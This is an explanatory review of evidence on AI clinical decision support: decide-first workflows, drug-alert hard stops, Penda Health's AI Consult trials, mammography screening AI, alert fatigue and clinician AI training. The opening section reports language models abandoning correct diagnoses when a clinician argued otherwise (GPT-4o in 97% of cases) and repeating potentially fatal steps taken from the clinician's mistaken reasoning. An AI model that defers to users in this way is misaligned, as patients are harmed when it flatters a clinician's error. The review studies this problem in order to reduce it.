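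An AI that repeats a doctor's reasoning is dangerous when the doctor is wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated such consultations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When given a clinician's mistaken reasoning, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis. The drop was about 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The mistaken reasoning also included harmful next steps. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

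Arguing with the model is a poor way to settle a disagreement, because a doctor who persuades the model learns little about which of them was right. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction in only about 27% of cases.

For models that conform readily to a user's opinion, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the AI's answer before entering one's own. The doctor can still decide first if the software hides the AI's answer from her. The software would send the case to the model without her opinion, store the reply, and reveal it once she had entered her own answer. Both answers would then be independent, unless the patient's notes already contain an earlier doctor's guess, as they often do.

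Where a doctor has to include her reasoning, Lopez and colleagues found that adding that she was not confident in it recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% on average, and kept 73% of the helpful ones.

### Required responses and hard stops

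Hospitals have more experience with forcing functions in drug ordering than in AI, and that experience shows that the strength of the block matters. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a warning about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common type of painkiller. The warning required doctors to respond, but it worked no better than a commercial warning that didn't. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for accepting or rejecting AI output could fail in the same way if they learn to pick the first item on the menu.

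*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a much stronger block that the same group also tested, designed to stop doctors prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. When a doctor ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. The doctor could get round the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

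The trial began in August 2006 and randomised 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk, which was already the usual practice. Clinicians who faced the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the block was still more effective than the phone call at the end of the trial.

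The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts received treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two had their warfarin delayed, by one day and by three. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

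Going without the blocked drug was also dangerous for patients with a serious infection or a high risk of clots, but the design treated blocking the order as the safe state. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had counted the bleeds it prevented.

Most prescribing alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In one exception, which resembles the Philadelphia trial, surgical wound infections increased after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

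A hard stop therefore suits orders that are almost never right. Strom's example, according to HCPLive, was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. AI output is a weaker basis for a hard stop than a fixed rule about two drugs, because the AI may be wrong about the patient and may also miss an urgent need. If a hospital bases a hard stop on AI output anyway, it needs a quick override that works at night and doesn't depend on somebody answering the phone.

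Bypassing the safeguard must not become a habit. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that large numbers of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones.

### Time and token answers

Estimates of how much time deciding first adds vary. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deciding first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After they excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds for each of 20 patients would add about half an hour to a doctor's day.

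These comparisons understate the drawback for a hospital that bought the software to save time, because a full first reading of every film removes most of the saving. Radiologists are then under strong pressure to skip that reading, and skipping it is easy. A radiologist can enter "normal" for each film, look at the AI's result and change her answer where the two disagree, and the record will wrongly show that she judged each film independently.

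In the veterinary study, the form started with every finding set to absent, so a participant could have revealed the AI's results without assessing anything. Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors, all from the second-opinion group, or 14% of that group. Some of them had pasted in the case without their own answers. These doctors were paid volunteers with a facilitator on hand, and staff with a full waiting room have more reason to skip their own assessment.

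Software can make token answers harder to give by not pre-filling the form and by asking the radiologist to mark the abnormality on the image, though a radiologist who enters "normal" has nothing to mark. It can also record how long she looked before answering. Four seconds is suspiciously short for a chest X-ray, but requiring a minimum time would only make her wait, without making her look more carefully.

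Another option is to hide the AI's result on a random one in ten films until the clinician has answered. This adds a tenth as much work as hiding it on every film, and she may take more care over a few blind readings than over hundreds. But it directly protects only the patients whose films she reads blind, because she still sees the AI's answer first on the rest.

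## Tools that check the clinician's work

A checking tool lets the clinician work unaided and alerts her only when it finds a likely error. By contrast, a clinician who decides first and then consults the AI sees its answer on every case. In the collapsed-lung example, the radiologist reads the film and writes "normal". An alert appears only if the software's own analysis suggests a collapse.

Checking a reading after the radiologist has made it limits the damage from the tool's misses. If the tool misses a collapse, the patient gets the same reading as without the tool. A tool that makes its suggestion first can turn a right answer into a wrong one on any case, but a checking tool can do so only where it raises an alert.

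Four kinds of error remain:

- The clinician makes a mistake and the tool misses it too, perhaps because the record lacks a crucial detail.
- The tool raises a correct alert and she dismisses it.
- The tool raises a false alert and she abandons a correct decision.
- She works less carefully because she expects the tool to catch her mistakes.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. The tool detects 60 of them and she corrects half of those, but false alerts lead her to change 5 correct decisions to wrong ones. She ends with 100 − 30 + 5 = 75 errors. If she then becomes less careful and makes 136 errors before the tool checks her work, and still corrects 30% of them, she ends with about 0.7 × 136 + 5 = 100 errors, as many as she originally made without the tool.

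Doctors often dismiss alerts even when the tool is right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments to read 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI tool's marks. In 339 readings of X-rays with a subtle collapsed lung, the doctors initially answered "no". After seeing the mark, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these (62%) and left the other 38% uncorrected. Every AI result in the survey was correct, so the findings don't cover false alerts.

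### AI Consult, step by step

The largest studies of an LLM in this role come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025, which runs automatically on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

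1. The clinician types her notes into the electronic record. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the model what she has written so far.
2. The model compares the notes with a prompt that summarises Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of serious and minor problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
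3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red, for critical concerns, opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge.
4. She changes her entry or leaves it. If she changes it, the model checks it again.

A red alert is weaker than a hard stop, because once the clinician has acknowledged it she can carry on as before.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

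Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first ran them when clinicians sent patients to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Penda also had to add the green tick, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The tick also shows that the software is running, but it means AI Consult gives reassurance as well as warnings.

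### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Penda measured how clinicians responded to alerts by the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the record still gave a red result. For comparison, it ran the tool in the background for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were apparently missing or ignoring many of its most serious warnings, although Penda's reviewers found the warnings generally sound.

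Penda responded by making the software faster and more reliable. It also had respected staff at each clinic coach their colleagues, and ran training sessions on real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and her rank among her peers. They also coached people who wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, when an alert comes too late. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. However, the clinicians with the worst rates did not improve, and they got worse towards the end.

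The share of visits with a red result on the first check of at least one part of the record also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. If clinicians had been relying on the tool to catch their mistakes, this share should have risen. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning. The same model prompted and measured the change, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that it flags less often.

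Rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts could encourage them to follow false ones. Following a false alert clears it, which improves the clinician's rank and counts as a success in the left-in-red rate.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the coaching, they made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, and either difference could have been due to chance.

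The tool would have to cover about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error and 14 to prevent one treatment error. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of these errors remained.

Many errors remained where the tool had raised no objection. The panel found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits whose last diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those whose last treatment check was green. The rates were higher after a final red, at 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment. They were almost uninformative for investigations, where the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinician who treats a green result as approval of her plan is misusing the tool.

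Some of these errors are matters of opinion. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors also rated visits from written records, and the tool encourages fuller notes, which may make the same care appear to contain fewer errors. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

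Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study with a colleague from Nairobi County, and OpenAI paid for it and selected the panel. These ties are a reason to give more weight to the later trial, although the study's random allocation and blinded ratings are strengths.

The study's review of harm reports found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger, but it did find cases in which the tool had failed to prevent harm. One infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The death came early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

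### No clear benefit to patients in the 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

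Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily misread this, because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable, since one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group. But the result is weak evidence that the tool helps, because the estimate changed direction after adjustment.

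In a sample of records from 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as great with the tool as without it. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial did not find the kind of slowdown seen in the earlier study.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice they had rated as safe and appropriate, so the main problem was underuse of good advice rather than over-reliance on bad advice.

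### Why better records did not show in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect the benefit implied by the earlier study. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 17.4. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Their estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, a range that includes a fall of 2.6. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

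Many errors in primary care also have no visible effect within two weeks. A child given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold still recovers, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to do harm. Patients' behaviour can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because people who leave with medicine feel they have been taken seriously.

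A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into their notes, so a better written plan may not always have meant different treatment. The specific decisions counted in the trial changed little. Among the patients with a high fever whom the experts reviewed, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

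The comparison group may also have been unusually good, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. The trial began four days after the earlier study in the same network ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have just spent weeks learning from AI Consult. If so, the difference between the groups would understate AI Consult's effect.

These explanations are compatible, and it isn't possible to tell from the trial how much each contributed. A newer model than GPT-4o might catch more errors, but treatment failures would be just as rare, and clinicians would still have to act on the alerts.

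### The safety net in German breast screening

Breast screening offers a clearer outcome, because a biopsy shows whether an alert was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and if either found them suspicious, a group of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used software with a "safety net".

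The radiologist first reads the images without AI marks. If she calls them normal but the software rates them as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to accept or reject it. The numbers fall steeply from one step to the next:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called them normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
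| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman was recalled for tests | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with roughly 15% of all women recalled in the study. The group discussion helped by filtering out half of the accepted alerts before recall. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

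Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The whole difference can't be attributed to the safety net, because the software also tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal" before anybody read them. Like the usual AI suggestion, these tags could sway the radiologist's judgment. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But because they still read the tagged examinations, they found 20 cancers among them.

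PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for the examinations tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction may be incomplete. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

AI acts more purely as a check when it comes after all the human readers. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a rollout in which two radiologists read each examination as usual, and the AI then flagged cases for further review. This found additional cancers but saved no reading time, because the review was added to the radiologists' usual work.

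### Replacing the second reader in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to save time. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and marks on suspicious areas when the score was 8 or higher, so the AI guided their reading rather than checking it afterwards.

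According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The workload would fall by about that much if nearly nine in ten examinations needed one reader instead of two.

A single reader, reassured by a low score, could have missed cancers that a second reader would have caught, but the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) did not rise. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that range is just below the 20% increase they had decided in advance to accept. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

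In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undiagnosed through the roughly two years of follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

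### False alerts when errors are rare

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. A checking tool is especially exposed to it, because it looks for the clinician's errors, which in a good department are much rarer than the disease. The share of alerts that are right is

e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions the tool detects, and f the share of right decisions on which it raises a false alert. The table applies this to an invented tool that detects 80% of errors and raises a false alert on 5% of correct decisions.

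| Clinician's error rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 decisions | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 98% |

The tool performs equally well in every row. At error rates like those the panel found at Penda, nearly every alert would be worth reading, but for a clinician who is wrong once in a hundred decisions, six alerts in seven would waste her time. AI Consult's results may therefore not carry over to a hospital where clinicians make fewer errors, even if the software works just as well there.

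Frequent checks make false alerts more likely during a visit. AI Consult made seven or eight checks per visit. If each of seven checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alert, a clinician who did everything right would still see at least one false alert in 30% of visits (1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30). One Penda clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for prescribing injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything.

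A developer can raise the threshold for an alert, which removes false alerts but also some correct ones. This can still prevent more errors if the clinician acts on a larger share of the correct alerts that remain. In the 1% row, suppose the clinician is so used to false alerts that she acts on only 20% of the 80 correct ones and fixes 16 errors. With a higher threshold, the tool might detect only 50 errors and give 50 false alerts. If she then acts on 60% of the correct alerts, she fixes 30 errors.

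PRAIM suggests that clinicians can tolerate a high share of false alerts if alerts are rare. Only 9% of the safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists accepted 48% of them. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and each marked a specific area that the radiologist could check.

Penda reduced its alerts partly by narrowing what it flagged. Early versions gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that clinicians had no time to fill, so Penda relaxed that rule and kept red alerts for omissions such as missing vital signs. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert triggered another check of the half-written note, and so another alert.

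A threshold that works in one place may need resetting elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software on live cases at 12 British screening sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to recalibrate the threshold. A hospital can find out whether it needs to do the same by first running the tool with its alerts hidden from clinicians, as Penda did for its comparison group, and counting how many alerts it would have raised and how many were right.

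## Courses and briefings on AI for clinicians

Clinicians who work with alerts, confidence scores or decide-first routines must still judge whether the software is right. AI literacy training is meant to improve that judgement by teaching them what AI tools can do, how they fail and how to check their output. Hospitals can provide it without changing the software. Researchers have rarely compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so it is unclear whether training leads clinicians to accept fewer wrong answers.

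### Three levels of training

In *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) proposed that all clinicians gain a general understanding of AI, that those who use a tool be trained on that product, and that a few local champions develop deeper skills. They focused on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and cited a review that had found few digital skills in the curricula for 71 British postgraduate specialties.

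The general training would take a few hours. Even a doctor who never uses AI receives referrals from colleagues who do, and her patients may ask her about it. She would learn that a tool's accuracy can differ between hospitals and change over time, and that often nobody can explain a particular output. The training would also correct the common belief that current clinical AI products keep learning from patients' data. This belief could easily lead to misuse. A radiologist who thinks the software learns from her corrections may expect it not to repeat a miss, but it will make the same mistake on the next similar film.

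Product-specific training covers how to operate the tool, which patients it is unsuitable for and what its errors look like. Users of the collapsed-lung reader might learn that it often misses small collapses when the patient was lying down. Misra and colleagues propose making the vendor responsible for this training, with help from the hospital because the vendor may not know the local risks. A vendor also has a commercial reason to emphasize its product's strengths.

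Such training can be short; the clinic staff who operated the retinopathy system had four hours of it. Penda's coaching on AI Consult also belongs at this level. Clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after the coaching, although other changes may have contributed.

Champions need deep knowledge of their own specialty and a broad grasp of the technical and practical issues. Their work typically begins at least two years before a tool goes into use. In the collapsed-lung example, the champion would suspect that a new scanner is causing more misses and know which experts to call. Misra and colleagues worry that, because such people are so scarce, vendors will hire them away or the NHS will move them into wider roles.

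The proposal comes from a commentary that includes no test of it. Most research on courses covers general training in using LLMs, so it provides little evidence about the value of product-specific training or champions.

### Trained doctors with and without an LLM

Before testing the traffic-light nudge, the team in Lahore ran two other trials with trained doctors. The first, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and randomised 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it.

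*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), a registered study plan, required participants to have taken a course on LLMs. The course had to include at least ten hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating output. LUMS, a university in Lahore, later reported that every participant had completed 20 hours, which included how to recognise AI errors.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Half the doctors could use the LLM alongside conventional resources. The others could use PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except LLMs, according to the registry entry *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. Experts graded the answers with the same kind of rubric as in the nudge trial.

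Doctors with the LLM averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

Both groups had taken the course, so the 27.5-point difference measures the value of having the LLM, not of the training. LUMS nevertheless presented the trial as suggesting that access to AI is not enough and that training in evaluating its output is essential. Support for that claim has to come from other trials, such as the one by Goh and colleagues, in which American doctors with GPT-4 but no comparable course scored only 2 points higher than those without it.

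The contrast looks stronger when one allows for how much each group could have gained. In Pakistan the LLM alone scored 11.5 points more than the doctors using it, or about 82.9%. In the American trial the model alone scored 92%. The share of the gap between unaided doctors and the model that access to it closed was

Pakistan: (71.4 − 42.6) / (82.9 − 42.6) = 71%

United States: (76 − 74) / (92 − 74) = 11%

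These results would make sense if the course had taught doctors to use the LLM well. But the trials also used different models and doctors from different health systems, and the American doctors scored higher without AI than the Pakistani doctors did with it. Doctors who find a case hard may rely more on an LLM, with or without training. A doctor who follows more of an LLM's advice is also likely to follow more of its wrong advice.

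The Pakistani doctors would have scored higher on average by copying the model's answers, but they outperformed it in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who could tell such cases from the rest would have scored higher than either the model or the doctors in the trial. Twenty hours of training evidently did not make the participants reliable at this, though it may have helped.

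### Trained doctors given wrong advice

The second trial tested the effect of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

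Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint and 9.1 to 18.9 in the published version. The doctors given flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, scoring 76.1% on that part compared with 90.5%.

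The average understates the loss on the vignettes with flawed advice. If the errors had no effect on the three vignettes with sound advice, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw its advice, the loss on those three vignettes among participants who did would be about 28 / 0.7 = 40 points.

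These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they combine the harm of being misled with the loss of good help. They do not show how the doctors would have done without an LLM. In the first trial, trained doctors without an LLM averaged only 42.6%. In the second, the unadjusted scores imply that doctors given flawed advice got about 62% on the flawed cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). Flawed advice may therefore have been better than none, perhaps because a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis can still list useful findings and tests. Comparing the two trials this way is shaky, because the cases may have differed in difficulty and the doctors in skill.

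The second trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training, whether or not one calls the effect automation bias. It does not show whether the training helped. Without it, the doctors might have lost more than the 14 points they did, or the same number, or fewer if the course had made them more comfortable with ChatGPT and so more likely to believe it.

Both groups had the education and received AI advice, so the 14-point difference between them does not measure the effect of either. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, nonetheless described it as a reduction caused by exposure to AI, and called the problem one of neurobiology rather than education.

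### The missing untrained group

To find out whether training reduces over-reliance, researchers would need to randomise doctors twice, first to training or no training, and then to sound or flawed advice. The trial in Pakistan had only the trained half of this design. An invented example shows what the full version could reveal:

| Group | Score with sound advice | Score with flawed advice | Loss |
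|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Training that teaches doctors to find errors | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Training that makes doctors ignore the LLM | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The last row describes a bad course, even though it has the smallest loss. If the LLM's advice is sound nine times in ten, untrained doctors average 77.5% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 55), while doctors who ignore the LLM average 60%. Researchers therefore have to report the scores with sound advice and with unsound advice, as well as the difference between them.

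The doctors without AI training should take a course of the same length on another subject, so that the extra attention doesn't explain the result. They could take the AI course after the trial. Randomising matters because doctors who sign up for 20 hours of AI training are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and so may follow its advice more readily. Nobody should warn participants that the test contains planted errors. Testing some of them again after several months would show whether they still remember to check for errors.

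The trial would have to be larger than those so far. The second Pakistani trial had 44 doctors. For an 80% chance of detecting that training had reduced a loss of 21 points to 14, researchers would need about 180 doctors if that trial's published confidence interval is right, or about 240 if the preprint's is.

A PubMed search finds no trial that randomised clinicians to training or no training and then measured how often they accepted wrong AI output, though one may exist elsewhere, for instance as a preprint. The later nudge trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences doesn't provide this comparison, because all 72 of its doctors had also been trained.

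Surveys of clinicians at work provide only weak evidence about the effects of training. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined nurses at one Romanian centre who used software that warns when a patient may be getting worse. Nurses with earlier training in AI governance were more likely to use the software as the hospital's procedures required. The link weakened when the researchers adjusted for how well each nurse knew the legal rules on AI, and it was not statistically significant after they weighted the data.

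The adjustment may have hidden a real benefit, since a course is meant partly to improve knowledge. The unadjusted link may have exaggerated the benefit, because conscientious nurses are more likely both to attend a course and to follow procedures. A nurse can also follow procedures and still fail to notice that a warning is wrong.

### A 90-minute course for general practitioners

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) studied a recorded 90-minute online course. The course covers using AI for diagnosis, treatment and triage, along with ethics, privacy and how to set up an account. It teaches doctors to examine the AI's answers and reasoning carefully before accepting them.

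The study included 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries, 94.5% of whom had no previous training in AI. They took a multiple-choice test without AI, watched the course, and then took a similar test in which they could use GPT-4. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. Doctors spent only about two minutes longer on the second test.

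Between the tests, the doctors took the course and also gained access to GPT-4, and the study had no control group to separate the two effects. Half the doctors began with one set of questions and half with the other, which controls for differences in difficulty between the sets but not for the effect of GPT-4. Qunaibi and colleagues argue that AI alone is unlikely to explain the gain, and cite the American trial in which doctors with unguided access to GPT-4 barely improved. The first Pakistani trial is evidence against this, because among doctors with the same training, those with access to an LLM scored 27.5 points higher than those without, more than the whole 20.7-point gain in this study.

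Qunaibi and colleagues considered a control group impractical, because the course was the doctors' incentive to take two long tests. They could have kept that incentive by randomly choosing half the doctors to take the AI-assisted test before the course instead of after it. Everyone would still have received the course and taken only two tests, and the difference between the halves on the AI-assisted test would have measured what the course added.

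Even that design would have measured total scores, not over-reliance. A doctor who copied every answer from GPT-4 could have passed, and the study did not report how often participants accepted the model's mistakes. Participants took longer over each question they got right, which Qunaibi and colleagues suggest may reflect more careful checking. The extra time could also have come from typing questions into GPT-4 and reading the replies.

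Either the course or GPT-4's help on the test also changed what doctors thought of AI. The share who believed that well-used AI is right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripled, and more doctors felt confident about using it with patients. The researchers treat this as one of the main benefits. Greater confidence helps doctors who had been ignoring good advice, but it can also lead to less checking. A course meant to prevent misuse should therefore test whether its graduates reject wrong answers, not only whether they feel ready to use AI.

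The participants were probably more enthusiastic than most doctors to begin with. Only about one in five of the 1,665 eligible registrants completed the course and both tests.

### Students who noticed the AI's influence

A course can also include practice with an LLM. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses alone, consulted the chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

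Accuracy improved from the first ranking to the second for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for 94. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve.

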